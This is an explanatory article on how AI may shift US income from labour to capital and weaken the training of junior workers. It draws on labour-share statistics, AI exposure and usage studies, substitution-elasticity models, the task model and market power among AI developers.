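# AI, labour's share of income, and the training of junior workers

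## What are the labour share and the training pipeline for junior workers?

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, as wages and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed. The rest is the capital share, which goes to owners as profits, interest and rent. The training pipeline is the sequence of hiring, supervised work and promotion by which novices in an occupation become experts. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given economists reason to worry about both. If machines can do more of the work, their owners may receive a larger share of the economy's income. Novices may also lose the practice that used to turn them into experts if machines take over entry-level work, the simpler tasks that employers usually give to newcomers.

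People discuss the two worries together because both are about who earns from work when machines can do more of it. The worry about training is also about who will be able to do the work later. A law firm that stops hiring beginners saves their salaries this year but may have nobody to promote in fifteen years.

### Labour share and capital share

Suppose a firm sells goods for 130 in a year and spends 30 of that on materials. Economists subtract the 30 because it is already counted as another firm's income, which leaves 100. The firm pays its ten workers 60 in wages and benefits and keeps 40 to cover interest, rent and the owners' profit. Its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. Statisticians calculate the national figure the same way, but they have to estimate how much of self-employed people's income counts as pay for work. A plumber who works alone, for example, pays no wages,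 and part of what he earns is a return on his van and tools.

The labour share can fall without pay falling. The share equals average pay divided by income per worker, so it falls whenever income per worker grows faster than pay.

| | Income after materials | Wages and benefits | Left for owners of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: ten workers, paid 6 each | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
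| Software raises output: ten workers, paid 7.5 each | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| Software replaces two workers: eight workers, paid 6 each | 100 | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Sales slump: ten workers, paid 4.8 each | 80 | 48 | 32 | 60% |

When the software raises output, everyone gets a 25% raise, but the labour share still falls by ten points because the owners' income nearly doubles. When the software replaces two people, the share falls by about as much and nobody gets a raise. In the slump, everyone loses a fifth of their pay and the share does not change. The labour share describes how income is divided, so knowing whether US workers are worse off now that it is at its lowest on record requires separate figures on pay and employment.

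The division matters because far fewer people live off capital than off work. Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. Unless ownership spreads, income that shifts from labour to capital goes mostly to that top tenth.

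### How a novice becomes an expert

A first-year lawyer at a commercial firm might spend weeks reading the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy, listing every clause that lets a supplier end its contract if the company changes hands. The work is dull, but the client pays enough for it to cover the junior's salary. A senior lawyer then reviews the list, strikes out most of it, and asks why a clause on page 40 is missing. After a few dozen such lists, the junior begins to recognise which clauses can stop a deal and which ones lawyers include out of habit. Later she negotiates these clauses, then advises clients, and eventually reviews a beginner's list herself. A junior programmer learns what makes a large system break in much the same way, by fixing small faults in other people's code.

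That judgement was a by-product of work that a client was paying for anyway. If an AI model produces the list instead, the client is still served, but the by-product disappears. Something like this may already be under way at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and that its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. Anthropic is hardly a typical employer, since it sells the tool in question. Still, it is looking for more judgement while giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to people at the stage where they would acquire it.

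The junior lawyer gains tacit knowledge from her marked-up list. This is know-how that people acquire through practice and contact with experts, and it is hard to write down. Codified knowledge is written down, and people can learn it from documents such as a statute, a textbook or the firm's own checklist. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily and makes tacit knowledge more useful. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but very little tacit knowledge, so on this account they are the easiest workers to do without.

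Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured an occupation's codified knowledge by the formal education it requires and its reliance on subjects like mathematics and law. They measured tacit knowledge by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires, along with activities like resolving conflicts and coaching. Both are rough measures, and the one for codified knowledge overlaps heavily with having a degree.

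Workers' opinions are consistent with this. A June report by Anthropic (2026) included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Respondents with at least fifteen years of experience gave a lower estimate of the share of their tasks AI could do alone, by roughly 10 percentage points, than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and a sense of context. Experienced workers know the unwritten part of a job best, but they also have the most reason to overrate its importance.

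### Rating what AI could do

Most research on either worry starts by sorting occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 22- to 25-year-olds hold 19% fewer jobs in exposed occupations than they would if their employment there had grown as fast as it did in less exposed ones. This finding depends on the exposure measure, because different measures count different workers as exposed.

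The standard ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took some 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. For each task they asked whether a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task is directly exposed if the model alone would be enough. It gets a separate label if someone would first have to build additional software around the model. Human raters applied these labels, and so did GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The usual score for an occupation is

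exposure = (share of tasks directly exposed) + ½ × (share of tasks that need additional software).

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need additional software, its exposure score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The estimate depends heavily on the ½ in this formula. By the human ratings, the share of US workers with more than half their tasks exposed is 3% if software that nobody has built yet counts for nothing, about 19% if it counts for half, and as high as 49% if it counts in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer models rate the tasks again and adjusted the results to fit records of actual use. By their index, fewer workers are exposed than in the 2023 ratings at the half weight, but more than in those ratings when only direct exposure counts. They write that how much credit to give unbuilt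 software is "a choice that no data can settle".

The ratings also depend on who does the rating. GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same label to only about two-thirds of the tasks, and most of the human raters knew language models better than they knew the occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and co-authors gave the same instructions to three newer models, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Their ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues point out that these jobs rely heavily on judgement and tacit knowledge.

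Eloundou and colleagues conceded that a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job tacitly requires, and that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if such lists describe most work badly. The omission is serious for anyone interested in training, because a list can include reviewing contracts but not what a beginner learns by reviewing them. A high score can therefore show that AI could take over a junior's tasks without showing what the occupation would lose. The ratings also don't separate tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace one.

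### Recording what people use AI for

Records of actual use can partly separate automating use, where AI does a task in a worker's place, from complementary use, where AI helps a worker do it. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches samples of anonymised Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks and sorts the conversations by how the person and the model divide the work. In its March report on the index, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes five kinds of conversation. In the two automating kinds, the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document") or only passes back errors and corrections. In the three complementary kinds, the user works through drafts with Claude, has Claude check something, or is trying to learn. Anthropic calls complementary use "augmentation", which has a different technical meaning in the theory of economic growth.

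On the Claude website, use has stayed split almost evenly between complementing people's work and automating it. Complementary use made up 57% of conversations in the first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). It later fell behind automating use, then recovered to 52% in November 2025, according to Anthropic, and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that automating use was dominant in 97% of tasks among businesses that build Claude into their own software, against 47% on the website, although the March 2026 report recorded a sharp fall in automation among those businesses. How people use Claude depends on the product as well as the task. Anthropic's June report found that people who wrote a blog post in the chat window typically went back and forth with Claude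 13 times, while people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically gave a single instruction.

These labels describe conversations and don't directly show what happens to jobs. A lawyer who has Claude translate a letter automates a task but keeps her job. If Claude helps her draft twice as fast, the use is complementary, but her firm may then hire one fewer junior lawyer, or hire more if cheaper drafting brings in enough new clients.

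Usage records also reflect who the users are. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) point out that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations but 8.8% of employment. They estimated the link between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The result varied by a factor of 1.9, and swapping Claude's consumer records for its business records reversed the sign. They conclude that usage records capture help to current users better than replacement of workers. That seems right, since people who have lost their jobs to AI no longer have work conversations to record.

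A task's absence from the usage records is hard to interpret. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic give the example of authorising drug refills, which the 2023 ratings mark as fully exposed but which they had never observed Claude doing. The law may prevent it, or pharmacies may use other software. Their own measure, "observed exposure", combines the ratings with usage records. It counts a task if it is rated feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work, giving full weight to automating use and half weight to complementary use. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible for AI, but observed exposure was 33%. Observed exposure was zero for 30% of US workers. Mouchel and colleagues note that the measure misses any task rated unexposed in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it.

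### How many people and firms use AI

AI use at work is now widespread but very uneven. Barr reported that in the Federal Reserve's household survey, published in May 2026, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. Firms had adopted AI more slowly, with under a fifth of US firms using it in Census Bureau survey data that the think tank Brookings cited earlier in 2026. Anthropic found that by February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. That figure is cumulative across the company's samples, and a few enthusiastic users may be enough for an occupation to count.

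## How far has labour's share fallen, and why did it fall before generative AI?

Labour's share of US income was falling long before anyone used generative AI at work. The official series fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly near 54% to 57% since 2010. So at least about seven points of that eleven-point fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

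### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour's share by dividing the pay and benefits of everyone who works in the nonfarm business sector by the value of what the sector produces. That sector accounted for about 76% of gross domestic product in 2025, according to the technical notes in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. The bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector.

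The same ratio can be written another way:

labour share = labour cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output

The share therefore falls whenever firms' prices rise faster than their labour costs per unit, as they did in the spring of 2026. In the second quarter, prices in the business sector (nonfarm businesses plus farms) rose at an annual rate of 7.4%, while labour costs per unit rose at 1.2%. This brought the share down to 52.8%, even though hours worked rose slightly. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion that quarter, compared with $74.4 billion the quarter before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

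Labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% for most of the period after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Barr said in remarks covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. After falling steeply in the 2000s, it changed less until the pandemic, and its recent slide has coincided with high profits. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist quoted by Phillips, found that the rate of return on capital in nonfinancial companies rose after the pandemic and was still high in early 2026.

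Figures for single quarters are somewhat uncertain because the bureau revises them. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a record low of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the figure had been revised to 53.7% by June. After further revisions, the first quarter is no longer the record low, because the share for the third quarter of 2025 is now lower.

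The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) index of labour's share, which sets 2017 at 100, fell 0.7%, from 94.4 in the second quarter of 2026 to 93.7 in the third. Taking 0.7% off the second-quarter share of 52.8% gives about 52.4%, but this estimate could be several tenths of a point too low because the bureau may have raised the second-quarter figure after September. The percentages available that month implied that the share had dropped by 1.7% between the first and second quarters, while the November index shows a drop of only 1.2%. Over the full year to the third quarter, the share fell by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point.

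Labour's share is lower by a second official measure. Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The measure covers the whole economy, including government, and is lower partly because it doesn't count any self-employment income as pay for work.

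In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.2%, while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1%.

### Europe and other rich countries

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, makes the best-known case for a worldwide fall. Using the corporate accounts in national statistics, they found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide had dropped by about five percentage points since the mid-1970s. The share fell in 42 of the 59 countries with at least fifteen years of data.

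Later work casts doubt on the European part of that fall. In several European countries, pay grew faster than productivity during the 1970s and pushed the labour share unusually high, so a decline measured from around 1980 is partly a return to normal. In *Labor Shares in Some Advanced Economies* (2019), Gilbert Cette, Thomas Koehl and Thomas Philippon adjusted for this, self-employment and housing income. They found no general decline across the countries they studied, although the US share did fall after 2000.

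Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) also found, in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, that statisticians in many European countries count large numbers of self-employed people and rented homes as part of the corporate sector, while US statisticians mostly don't. After they adjusted for this difference, labour's share was fairly stable in most of the large European economies but still fell in the United States. That contrast is hard to explain by any worldwide force, such as the falling price of computers.

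### How much of the US fall is a matter of measurement?

The treatment of the self-employed matters most for the bureau's own series. The bureau counts a surgeon who owns her practice as earning the average employee's hourly pay, and treats the rest of her income as a return on capital. If incomes like hers grow faster than employees' pay, the measured labour share falls even though she is paid for the same work as before. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the published fall over the previous quarter-century to this problem. Some pay for work is also recorded as profit inside companies, because many working owners have reorganised their firms to receive profits instead of a salary, which lowers their tax. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan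 and colleagues used tax records to estimate that this relabelling explains about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labour share between 1978 and 2017.

Depreciation is the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. The bureau's series counts it in the capital share, but nobody can spend it without running the business down. Suppose a firm has an income of 100, pays workers 60 and needs 12 to replace worn-out machines. Labour gets 60% of gross income and 68% of the 88 left after depreciation. If pay drops to 56 and depreciation rises to 18, as it might when a firm swaps long-lived machinery for computers, labour's gross share falls by four points but its net share stays at 68%. Benjamin Bridgman (2018), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, found that the fall in the US labour share is smaller after subtracting depreciation and taxes on production. How much smaller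 depends on the starting year. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that net shares had also fallen in most countries.

Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) showed that the whole long-run increase in capital's net share in large rich economies since 1948 came from housing. But housing can't explain much of the fall in labour's share in the bureau's series, which already excludes owner-occupied homes.

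The largest correction concerns software and research. Suppose a firm with an income of 100 pays its workers 60, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old accounting rules the software was a cost, and the labour share was 60%. US statisticians now count the software as an investment worth 10, which raises the firm's income to 110. Pay is still 60, so the labour share falls to 54.5%. Statisticians applied the new rules to past decades too, but the change lowers the share more in recent years because firms now spend more on software and research. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, 2020) found that the accounting change explains the entire long-run US decline.

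That result depends on assigning all of the extra income to capital, which is the official convention. It is also consistent with a real fall in labour's share, because the income from software a company owns goes to its shareholders, while the programmers receive only their salaries unless they own shares.

*Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2023) estimates that shares and options make up almost 45% of the pay of highly skilled US workers, and that counting them as labour income removes over 60% of the fall in the labour share since the 1980s. National accountants already count some of this pay as wages, for instance when employees exercise most kinds of stock option, so the correction to the official labour share is probably smaller.

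These corrections overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, a programmer who is paid in shares to write software affects two of them. Subtracting a third, 60% and then all of the fall would also imply that labour's share had risen steeply. The corrections rest on data that end before 2020, so they don't cover the most recent fall. The fall in the 2000s seems to be real but smaller than in the published series, perhaps by a third if we correct only for the self-employed.

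### Five explanations

News reports tend to name several causes of the fall. GDN Online, for example, lists weaker unions, the move of well-paid factory work abroad and, more recently, automation. Economists have tried to measure the effect of each, along with the effects of cheaper capital goods and the growth of dominant firms.

**Cheaper capital goods.** Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the price of machinery, computers and other investment goods had fallen by about a quarter relative to consumer goods. Whether this lowers labour's share depends on how firms respond. If equipment costs 25% less, a firm that buys 40% more of it spends 5% more on equipment, while a firm that buys only 20% more spends 10% less. Economists summarise this response with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour in production. Cheaper capital lowers labour's share only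 if the elasticity is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries where investment goods had become cheaper at different rates, estimated an elasticity of about 1.25, and concluded that cheaper capital explained about half of the global fall in labour's share.

Most other estimates are below 1, which implies that cheaper machines should have raised labour's share rather than lowered it. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data from individual US factories to estimate a value between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

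**Dominant firms.** Labour's share of national income can fall even if it stays the same at every firm. Suppose a large retailer pays 40% of its income to workers and its small competitors pay 70%. If the retailer grows from a fifth of the industry to half, the industry's labour share drops from 64% to 55%. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found this pattern in US census data on firms from 1982 to 2012. The labour share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. The fall came mainly from business shifting to firms with lower labour shares, while the average firm's labour share changed little.

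In *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021), Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent confirmed that the typical factory's labour share rose slightly between 1967 and 2012, while the share for manufacturing as a whole fell from 62% to 41%. The factories responsible for the fall saw their labour shares drop as they grew, rather than having low shares from the start. Their shares usually recovered within five to eight years, which doesn't fit the idea of a fixed group of superstars taking over the market.

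Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. Automation takes tasks away from workers, and new kinds of work give them others. They estimate that automation reduced demand for US labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation sped up, reducing demand by 0.70% a year, while the creation of new tasks slowed, raising it by only 0.35%.

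Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the two effects from changes in each industry's labour share, after adjusting for wages and the cost of capital. The weakness of this method is that it would also attribute to automation a fall caused by firms raising prices or breaking a union. They did check their estimates against direct signs of automation, such as the use of robots, and found a correlation. This supports automation as a cause but can't confirm how much it contributed.

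**Trade.** When a US furniture maker starts buying its frames from abroad, the manufacturing work leaves the country while the design, brand and profits stay. Elsby and colleagues found that the labour share had fallen furthest in industries whose products or parts faced the most competition from imports. If the link is causal, rising imports account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which employees' share of income fell over the quarter-century they studied. Simple trade theory predicts that labour's share should rise in the countries that gain the work, but Karabarbounis and Neiman found that it had fallen in China, India and Mexico too.

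**Weaker bargaining power.** Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, estimated how much extra pay US workers received because they belonged to a union, or worked for a large firm or in a high-paying industry. This extra pay fell from about 12% of nonfinancial companies' income in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, enough to explain most or all of the decline in those companies' labour share. But most of the fall in private-sector union membership came before the labour share's steepest fall. Membership dropped from 17% of workers in 1983 to 9% in 2000, and only to 6% by 2022. Elsby and colleagues also found little sign that the labour share had fallen more in industries that lost more of their union members.

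### Why the explanations can't be added up

Economists have attributed half of the fall in labour's share to cheaper capital, over four-fifths to trade and perhaps all of it to bargaining power. These three explanations alone add up to more than twice the actual fall. The sum is rough because the studies cover different places and years, but Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield found the same overcounting throughout the literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022). They trace much of it to studies that measure different stages of the same process.

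The same fall in the labour share can fit several explanations. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo followed some 55,000 French manufacturers, 598 of which bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The firms that bought robots were large, and their labour share fell as they grew at their competitors' expense. Economists could attribute the resulting fall in the industry's labour share to automation, or to dominant firms with low labour shares taking over the market. If the threat of robots also led a union to accept lower pay, they could attribute part of the same fall to weaker bargaining power.

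Grossman and Oberfield also warn against using comparisons between industries or firms to estimate changes in the national labour share. Suppose imports close furniture factories and the workers find jobs in restaurants, where wages are a larger share of income. The furniture industry's labour share may fall sharply while the national share hardly moves, because restaurants now make up more of the economy. Such comparisons can also miss effects that are the same everywhere. If cheaper computers lowered the labour share by two points in every industry, a study comparing industries would find no effect.

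## How could AI move income from labour to capital?

Explanations for the earlier fall in labour's share include cheaper capital, automation and dominant firms, and AI could bring more of each. Firms could buy AI instead of hiring people, AI could take over tasks that only people used to do, and the companies that sell AI could charge much more than it costs them to run. Any of these could lower labour's share, but their effects on pay are very different.

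### AI as a cheap substitute for workers

Joel Prakken, formerly chief US economist at S&P Global, gives a simple version of the argument in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He describes AI agents, programs that carry out work with little supervision, as near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, and notes that the price of using them is falling rapidly. If firms respond by buying so much more capital that their spending on it rises relative to wages, labour's share falls.

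The strength of that response is the elasticity of substitution, or s. Economists usually work out its effect with a production function in which s is constant. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = [a × K^((s − 1)/s) + (1 − a) × L^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital counts in production. If firms compete for workers and machines, a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, and a worker earns what one more worker would add. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

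return per unit of capital ÷ wage = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^(−1/s)

Capital therefore earns less per unit, relative to the wage, as it becomes more plentiful. To get from these prices to total incomes, we multiply both sides by K/L:

capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

Suppose income is initially split 50:50 between capital and labour, and capital per worker then doubles. If s is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so the ratio of capital income to labour income rises from 1 to 2^0.2, or about 1.149, and labour's share falls to about 46.5%. If s is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, so the ratio falls to about 0.841 and labour's share rises to about 54.3%. The results differ because the return on each machine, relative to the wage, falls by about 43% in the first case and 58% in the second. A 50% fall would exactly offset the doubling of machines per worker. This happens when s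 is 1, and the shares then stay at 50:50.

The average wage rises in both examples, by about 33% when s is 1.25 and 51% when it is 0.8, because each worker has more equipment. Wages could fall instead if AI is a separate kind of capital that competes with workers for the same buildings and machinery. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds 1. If the amount of other capital stays the same, more AI still raises wages when the elasticity is between 1 and about 3, and lowers them when it is higher.

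Most estimates for ordinary capital are below 1. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021). The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.5 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency to publish positive and statistically significant results more often than others. They detected the bias because imprecise estimates tended to be larger than precise ones, which shouldn't happen if researchers publish whatever they find. When they also gave more weight to the methods they considered best, the average fell to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extended up to 0.6.

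The estimates disagree partly because wages and technology change at the same time. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and factories install 8% more machines per worker. That looks like an elasticity of 0.8. But if better machines came on the market in the same years, the factories might have bought many of them anyway. Economists can't separate the two causes using national figures on output, capital and labour, so they look for differences in wages or machine prices that are unrelated to technology.

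Oberfield and Raval used wage differences between parts of the United States to estimate an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a single factory. Their estimate for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because factories that rely more on machinery also gain customers from their competitors when wages rise. The elasticity was higher still when they allowed for changes in the technology available to factories, but it remained below 1. Gechert and colleagues found that studies comparing countries tend to report higher elasticities than studies comparing industries, and they trust the industry comparisons more. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 came from comparing countries.

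These estimates may not apply to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI adoption in developing economies, treats the elasticity between AI and workers as its most important number, but cautions that Oberfield and Raval's estimates are for traditional capital. Unlike a lathe, an AI agent that answers customers' emails may not need an operator. Prakken expects AI agents to push the overall elasticity above 1, and studies using factory data from 1972 to 2007 can't rule this out.

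### AI that takes over tasks

Labour's share can also fall when the elasticity is below 1, if technology changes which work needs people. Oberfield and Raval concluded that this kind of change caused the fall in labour's share of US manufacturing income. They estimated that technology favouring capital reduced the share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, and that the rising cost of labour offset only part of the loss.

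The task model of Acemoglu and Restrepo, which treats production as a list of tasks, describes how this happens. Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks and the income that went with them. It also has a productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, output grows, and firms need more people for the tasks that remain. New tasks for people work in the opposite direction to displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for labour's share can be rearranged as

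labour share ÷ capital share = [T/(1 − T)] × (relative cost of labour)^(1 − s)

T is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. The relative cost of labour is the wage divided by the return on capital, adjusted for the productivity of each. It affects labour's share through the substitution mechanism again, so the direction of the effect depends on whether s is above or below 1. Automation reduces T, and Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this lowers labour's share in an industry whatever the value of s. AI could therefore lower labour's share even if all the low estimates of s are right.

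When s is 1, the second half of the formula drops out and labour's share equals its share of tasks. Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally weighted tasks, and AI takes over six of those 60. Labour's share falls from 60% to 54%. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. With the same number of people in work, the average wage therefore rises only if output per worker grows by more than 11.1% (60/54 − 1).

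Whether output grows that much depends on how cheap the machines are and how much firms invest afterwards. In the table below, machines can at first do the six tasks for 30% less than workers.

| | Tasks done by people | Output per worker | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 of 100 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| After automation, with the same amount of capital | 54 of 100 | 101.4 | 54.8 | 54% |
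| After firms have invested more | 54 of 100 | 115.6 | 62.4 | 54% |

If the amount of capital stays the same, output hardly grows and the average wage drops by almost 9%. But capital is now more useful, so its return rises and firms have a reason to invest. If they keep investing until the return falls back to its original level, each worker ends up with about a third more capital, and the average wage is 4% higher than before automation. Even then, labour's share stays at 54%. Building that much capital could take years, and the people who used to do the six tasks may never recover their old pay.

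Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that automation is most likely to reduce demand for labour when it replaces cheap labour with machines that are only slightly better. An automated phone line that costs nearly as much as a call centre puts the staff out of work without raising output much. A very capable AI system would displace more people, but it would also raise demand for everyone else's work far more.

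### Could a lower labour share raise wages?

Economists disagree about how often pay rises while labour's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, a working paper from January, argue that we should expect this combination from further automation in rich countries. A 1% cut in labour's share takes 1% off the wage directly, but moving work to capital can also raise output. If output rises by more than 1%, the wage goes up. The wage is highest at the share where the two effects balance. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on capital per hour worked.

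They then estimated that labour's share was above that level in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and all nine other European countries they studied. Wages would gain least from a lower share in Italy and most in Denmark. In the United States, which has the longest data, they estimated that a 1% fall in labour's share raises wages by 2.4%. The US share fell by an average of 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which by this estimate added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual wage growth, or about 16% of real wage growth over the period. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimated that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

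The result holds only if firms compete and labour's share falls because of better technology or more capital. If companies with market power push the share down by raising prices or holding down pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall. They put the US elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.92. At that value, more capital alone would raise labour's share, so any beneficial fall would have to come from technology. But economists have attributed part of the actual US decline to dominant firms and weaker unions, so it is risky to treat all of it as a gain in efficiency.

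Another weakness of the 2.4% estimate is that it can depend on the unit used to measure capital, which should make no difference to wages. Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked to calculate how much output grows when work moves to capital. If a country has $150 of capital per hour, the logarithm is about 5, and the formula implies that moving work to capital raises output a great deal. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the figure is 0.15, its logarithm is about −1.9, and the formula implies that moving work to capital lowers output. A falling labour share would then reduce wages, unless the elasticity fitted to the new numbers were far lower than either of the two Autor and Kausik report. Economists can avoid the problem by measuring capital and labour relative to a starting value, which is known as normalisation.

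I therefore put little weight on the 16%. The broader claim that wages can rise while labour's share falls is much safer, because it also follows from the task model, as the last row of the table shows. Autor and Kausik point out that the average wage can rise while pay falls in some sectors, and that a lower labour share widens inequality because so few people own much capital.

### Profits of AI developers

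Market power could turn the savings from AI into profit for the companies that sell it. Suppose an insurer pays its staff 100 to process claims, and an AI model that costs 10 to run can do the same work. If several developers sell equally good models, they undercut one another until the price is close to 10. The insurer saves about 90, and if insurers compete too, most of that reaches customers as lower premiums. Customers can spend the money on other things, which turns some of it into other people's wages. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge 95. The insurer saves 5, and the developer makes a profit of 85. The claims staff lose their work in both cases, but with a single developer nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of one company.

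*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes strong competition among AI developers. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and Meta was giving its models away. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

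At such prices, developers can't recover the cost of training, which they have to finance before they sell anything. The research group Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and spending on computing power for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. If customers pay developers a total of $3 billion a year on top of running costs, and each developer has to spend $1 billion a year to keep its model competitive, the market can support three developers. If that cost triples and revenue doesn't grow, the market can support only one. Revenue has also been growing, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether revenue or costs will grow faster.

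Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market to the early years of online platforms, when many companies accepted losses in the hope of being among the few survivors, and the survivors went on to earn monopoly profits. The comparison is imperfect. People join a social network because their friends use it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, so AI customers have less reason to choose the same provider. However, a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, which online platforms could not do. Korinek and Vipra argue that this might let the leader keep extending its lead. Barr made the same point in his July speech, adding that the leading companies' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented".

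Competition between developers also does little to reduce profits elsewhere in the supply chain. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. A developer that sells its model at cost still has to buy chips, so part of what its customers pay can become profit for the chipmaker. Some of these profits go to workers, because companies compete for a small number of AI researchers and pay them extremely well. That would reduce the fall in labour's share but help very few people.

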